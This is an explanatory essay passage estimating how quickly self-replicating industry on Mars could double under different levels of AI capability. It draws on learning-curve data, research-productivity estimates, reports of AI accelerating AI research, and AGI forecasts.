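Machines that double weekly would lose a much larger share of their time. They would need about ten months instead of six to cover the ground outside the polar regions, and might then have to wait most of another year for the Sun to rise over the pole still in darkness.

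## How much depends on AI going beyond human level?

Starting from one square mile, machines that doubled every week could cover most of Mars before machines that doubled every year had filled a second square mile. The commenter thought the outcome would depend on whether AI goes far beyond human level. But AI could also make factories much better without inventing a new kind of industry, and this middle possibility matters a great deal on Mars.

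### Running, improving and inventing

AI might run existing kinds of industry without people. It might also improve designs that engineers already understand, such as thin solar panels and short-lived machines. Or it might invent kinds of industry that nobody can yet design. The table shows what each ability would make possible. The Martian figures assume that the machines run on sunlight and make all their own parts.

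| What AI can do | Doubling time on Earth | Doubling time on Mars | Time to cover Mars from one square mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run existing kinds of industry | 9 to 14 months, with fossil fuels | at least 2.2 to 2.5 years | at least 56 to 65 years |
| Improve known designs | 4 to 8 months | about 5 to 7 months | 12 to 16 years |
| Invent new kinds of industry | days to weeks | a week to a month | 6 months to 2 years |

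The top row needs no new technology. The same industry would double more slowly on Mars because it would have to run on weak sunlight instead of fossil fuels.

The 56-year figure is too optimistic for an AI that can only run existing factories, because no existing factory would work on Mars. Its furnaces would lack oxygen, its coolers would lack air, and many of its parts would need metals that nobody has found there. Someone would have to redesign almost every machine before Mars could have any self-replicating industry.

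Human engineers could do much of this work, and AI at human level could do it sooner. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated that all the world's computers could run at most about 100 million AI workers, if each needed as much computation as a human brain. That is roughly ten times the number of researchers in the world, and chip makers have added a lot of computing power since 2023. A company can also copy its best AI system as often as it likes, which it can't do with its best engineer. So improving known designs would take many AI engineers, but they wouldn't have to be smarter than people.

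Earth's industry could also speed up before robots are ready. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar describe a stage in which AI directs human workers, for instance by watching them through a phone and advising them as they work. They expect output to rise about tenfold as workers perform better, firms are better run and people move from office work to manual jobs. The extra output would make it easier to build the rockets and the seed, though Mars has no workers for AI to direct.

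### What if factories get faster as they multiply?

Assuming a constant doubling time leaves out the learning curve, which is the observed fall in a product's unit cost as cumulative production rises and the industry improves with practice. Davidson and Hadshar argue that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. They collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve.

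| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

They judged from these figures that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. The estimate for robots themselves comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that didn't provide its raw data.

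Suppose that the growth rate doubles every k doublings of the stock. Each doubling then takes 2^(−1/k) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, the total is

T × (1 + r + r² + …) = T / (1 − r), where r = 2^(−1/k)

This total is finite even if the doublings never end. It comes to 2T if k is 1, 4.8T if k is 3 and 7.7T if k is 5. Factories that took a year to double at first would therefore cover Mars in two to eight years.

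The model becomes absurd towards the end. The last of the 26 doublings would take 11 days if k is 5, and 27 hours if k is 3. If k is 1, the machines would have to build half of all the machinery on the planet in less than a second.

Davidson and Hadshar found the same thing when they extended the curve for Earth. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion of them if each used as much energy as a human body. That billionfold increase would cut the doubling time to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on k. They took this only as a sign that robots could reach doubling times of days or weeks before Earth was full.

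Starting the count from humanoid robots overstates the room for learning. Power stations, steelworks and chemical plants have a long history, so their cumulative production cannot grow a billionfold. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now, which is between 11 and 12 doublings. If industrial experience grew by the same factor and k were 3, a doubling time of one year would fall to 25 days rather than a few hours.

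### Problems with the learning-curve model

Cheaper products do not always make an economy grow faster. American output has grown roughly ninefold since 1947, but Binder estimates that the economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved over the same period. Learning might still speed up growth in an automated economy, because it would have more reason to save on machines than on labour. However, past cost reductions are weak evidence of how quickly this would happen.

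The figure of three doublings for the whole economy comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who measured how much research it takes to raise productivity. The figure isn't really a learning curve either, so an industry that built more of the same factories without doing more research might improve more slowly.

Learning also depends on an industry's total production to date, and a small Martian seed adds very little to that. Suppose Earth has already made a billion tonnes of similar machinery when a seed of 26,000 tonnes lands. The Martian machinery would have to double about fifteen times to match that amount and so double the combined total. If Earth made no more and k were 3, covering Mars would take about 19 years instead of five.

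Earth's industry would keep growing, and better designs could reach Mars by radio in minutes. With k at 3, two doublings of Earth's industry would cut a one-year doubling time to under eight months before the Martian factories started. Robots might improve much more, since their production starts from almost nothing. But some improvements would require experience on Mars, such as learning how Martian dust wears out bearings.

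Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one slow type of capital could hold back the rest. If half the machinery in a factory gets easier to build, with k at 3, while the other half never does, the doubling time can never fall below six months, and covering Mars takes 15 years. If only a tenth never improves, it takes seven years. Energy and chemicals, both essential for solar panels, might need as many as ten doublings to halve their costs. If the whole industry learned that slowly, covering Mars would take more than 12 years.

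Physical limits would also stop the acceleration. In the next table, the first doubling takes a year and later ones get shorter until they reach a minimum. That minimum is 24 days for Binder's solar power system on Mars and 5.5 months for machines that average 10 kilograms per square metre.

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate (k) | No minimum | Minimum of one week | Minimum of 24 days | Minimum of 5.5 months |
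|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2.4 years | 3.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 3 | 4.8 years | 4.9 years | 5.5 years | 13.0 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 7.5 years | 7.6 years | 13.5 years |

In the last column, a fivefold difference in k changes the total by only a year, because these machines soon grow as fast as sunlight allows. A prediction of two to eight years therefore holds only if machinery for a whole industry can shrink to a kilogram or two per square metre.

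### Would superintelligence learn faster from each factory?

All the data on learning curves come from industries run by people. A reader of the article on the industrial explosion argued that superintelligent AI should need fewer doublings to halve its costs, because it would learn more from each experiment. A co-author replied that AI might learn ten times as much from every robot it built, but that this would be a one-time gain. In that case, superintelligence would reach a given doubling time with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, then follow the same curve.

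The two views lead to similar dates for Mars. Learning ten times as much per robot is like starting with ten times as much experience, or 3.3 doublings. With k at 3, the first doubling would take under six months and the machines would cover Mars in 2.2 years, ignoring physical limits. If superintelligence halved k to 1.5 and the first doubling still took a year, covering Mars would take 2.7 years.

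The reader then asked whether a group of mediocre ten-year-olds could become as good as adults at building robots just by building ten times as many. The author thought the children might never make a working robot, however many times they tried. This is a better argument for superhuman AI than the claim that it would have a faster learning curve. Human engineers might likewise get stuck at some level of technology, perhaps well short of machines that copy themselves in a week, while a more capable AI could keep going.

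### Could AI invent a much faster industry?

There is no physical reason for AI to stop at human level. Davidson and colleagues measured AI progress by effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how well the software uses it. They estimated that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, better chips by six, and more chips by five if all the energy came from Earth.

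The software estimate starts from the roughly 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime. A future model was expected to use 100,000 times as many, which suggests five orders of magnitude of waste. Another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude of efficiency could come from better teaching and improving on the brain itself. The estimate comes from a self-described rough research note, which warns that progress could slow long before reaching the limits.

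Those limits allow far more improvement in AI than in the best metal plants, which already use only about twice the minimum energy. Most of the gains would have to come from much lighter or faster machines, but nobody has designed a steelworks or machine-tool factory that saves as much weight as Binder's solar film.

More research would help, but with diminishing returns. The estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu take from Bloom's study implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%, so a thousandfold increase would raise it about ninefold. If all of that gain went into faster replication, factories that had doubled every year would double about every six weeks. To do that on Martian sunlight, they would have to average less than 2.5 kilograms per square metre, if each kilogram took 50 MJ to make. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the data from human researchers,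 but it suggests that AI researchers could, through numbers alone, take industry most of the way from yearly to monthly doubling.

Sceptics could answer that physical tests would take a million AI researchers just as long as a hundred people. New materials have usually taken decades to reach the market. Chemists were developing lithium batteries in the 1970s, but Sony didn't sell the first lithium-ion battery until 1991. Researchers made the first perovskite solar cell in 2009, and industry still doesn't make the film that Binder designed.

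Much of that time was spent raising money, persuading manufacturers and trying ideas one after another. AI could run thousands of trials at once. Panels that have to last one year instead of 25 would also need shorter tests.

Some tests still have to follow one another, since engineers can't test the second version of a factory until they know what went wrong with the first. Suppose a new industry needs ten rounds of building, testing and redesign. These take five years at six months a round, or ten months at one month a round, however many researchers work on them.

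Good theory can reduce the number of rounds. Modern engineers can get a rope bridge right the first time because they know the physics and can measure the rope, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. Simulation should work similarly well for circuits and simple structures. It is less reliable for wear, cracks and contamination, which often start from tiny flaws that nobody has measured. A factory with no people to repair it would be especially sensitive to these problems.

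Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, published by Forethought, discusses the case for weekly doubling and the limits set by natural resources. A reader commented that the bottleneck in manufacturing has always been tooling and supply chains rather than design. This objection matters most at the start, because existing factories, which take months to double, would have to build the first generation of any faster industry, and perhaps several generations of tools before it. After that, the new industry could make its own tools.

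Weekly doubling therefore seems possible, but it would take many inventions that all have to work together. Doubling in five to seven months needs much less invention, because engineers already know roughly which changes to make. L Rudolf L's doubling times, which stay at around a year for decades, look too slow if AI advances well beyond human level. Kokotajlo allows a year or two for factories to start doubling as fast as grass does, which leaves very little time for failed tests.

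### How much AI research does AI do?

If superhuman AI arrives soon, it will probably be because AI helped to build it. Some of the clearest evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The team found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck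 over the next year, but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 times if they include models from other companies. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said the exact amount was hard to determine, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

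According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is far more than the 1.9-fold increase in the models' rate of progress. The two figures cover different periods, and people may exaggerate in an informal poll. But AI research also needs computing power and time for training runs, which faster staff can't supply. Factory research would be even more limited in this way, since its experiments also need furnaces and ore.

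Other companies have reported progress too. OpenAI published OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)|the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the company's High level for AI self-improvement. In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it had not reached the point where AI designs its own successor without human help, and that it did not consider this inevitable.

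All this evidence concerns software, and much of it comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check in seconds. Nobody has shown a similar acceleration in designing smelters or machine tools, where testing an idea can take months.

### What can robots do without people?

Robots have had enough strength and precision for factory work for decades, but they lacked competent control. Binder points out in AI Frontiers that industrial arms have exceeded human precision and force for over half a century, and that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. He also argues that robots don't need perfect hands, since amputees have farmed and welded with two rigid hooks and no sense of touch.

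Robot control is improving, but from a low level. By August 2026, robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and large language models could operate robot arms and fly drones. Rebuilding a jammed ore crusher is much harder than folding a shirt, because the robot has to work out what is wrong, use heavy tools and avoid causing more damage. Binder himself writes that current AI is not close to doing all human work, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

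Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow automation of physical work one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth. They still think it is unlikely to prevent such growth, partly because the last tasks to be automated bring the largest gains. By their formula, automating 90% of tasks could raise output about thirtyfold even if the remaining tasks were serious bottlenecks, as long as people moved into those tasks. Factories on Mars would need robots to do the last 10% too, which may include the repairs that are hardest for robots.

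### When might AI go beyond human level?

The commenter expected vastly superhuman AI, and the industrial technology it would invent, by 2040. Several recent forecasts put the AI much earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, gives a median of three years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do. It also predicts that the recent pace of improvement will slow in 2026 or 2027. OpenAI aims to have an AI that can work as a researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

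Erdil and Besiroglu were much more cautious in a 2025 interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Thirty years from then is 2055, when the scenario's factories finish covering Mars. One of them compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion", since many things besides power changed at the same time.

If AI progress continued at 1.9 times its old pace, thirty years of progress would take about 16 years, bringing AGI forward to about 2041. This adjustment is crude, because the doubts behind the 2025 forecast were not only about the speed of AI research. But it shows how much the forecast could change if METR's estimate is right and the acceleration lasts.

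People could also decide to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to do so. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed.

If superhuman AI arrived early, the commenter's 2040 date would be more plausible but still uncertain. Arrival in 2030 would leave ten years to invent and build a new kind of industry, enough for many rounds of testing, while arrival in 2038 would leave two. None of these forecasts covers how long that work would take.

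Even a late invention could change when the machines finish covering Mars. Suppose that factories cover one square mile at the end of 2037 and double yearly, and that machines able to double weekly replace them at the start of 2050. By then the factories would cover 4,096 square miles, and covering the planet would take 14 more doublings. Those would take 14 weeks, or perhaps a year or two with transport delays and the polar winter. The machines would therefore finish about a decade earlier than if they had kept doubling yearly.

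Economists who debate explosive growth usually mean something much slower. Erdil and Besiroglu define it as growth of 30% a year and put the odds of it by 2100, following widespread automation, at about even. An industry growing at that rate would double every 2.6 years and take 69 years to cover Mars. One participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* doubts that growth would reach even 30%, because earlier transformative technologies did not produce explosive growth. Those technologies still needed people to run them, so there is good reason to expect full automation to be different, but no economy has yet been fully automated.

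Like Binder's model, learning curves are open to the objection that they show what is possible rather than what is likely. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their work extends economic models well beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them hold. The learning-curve model extrapolates data from human industries through 26 doublings on Mars, which has no industry yet.
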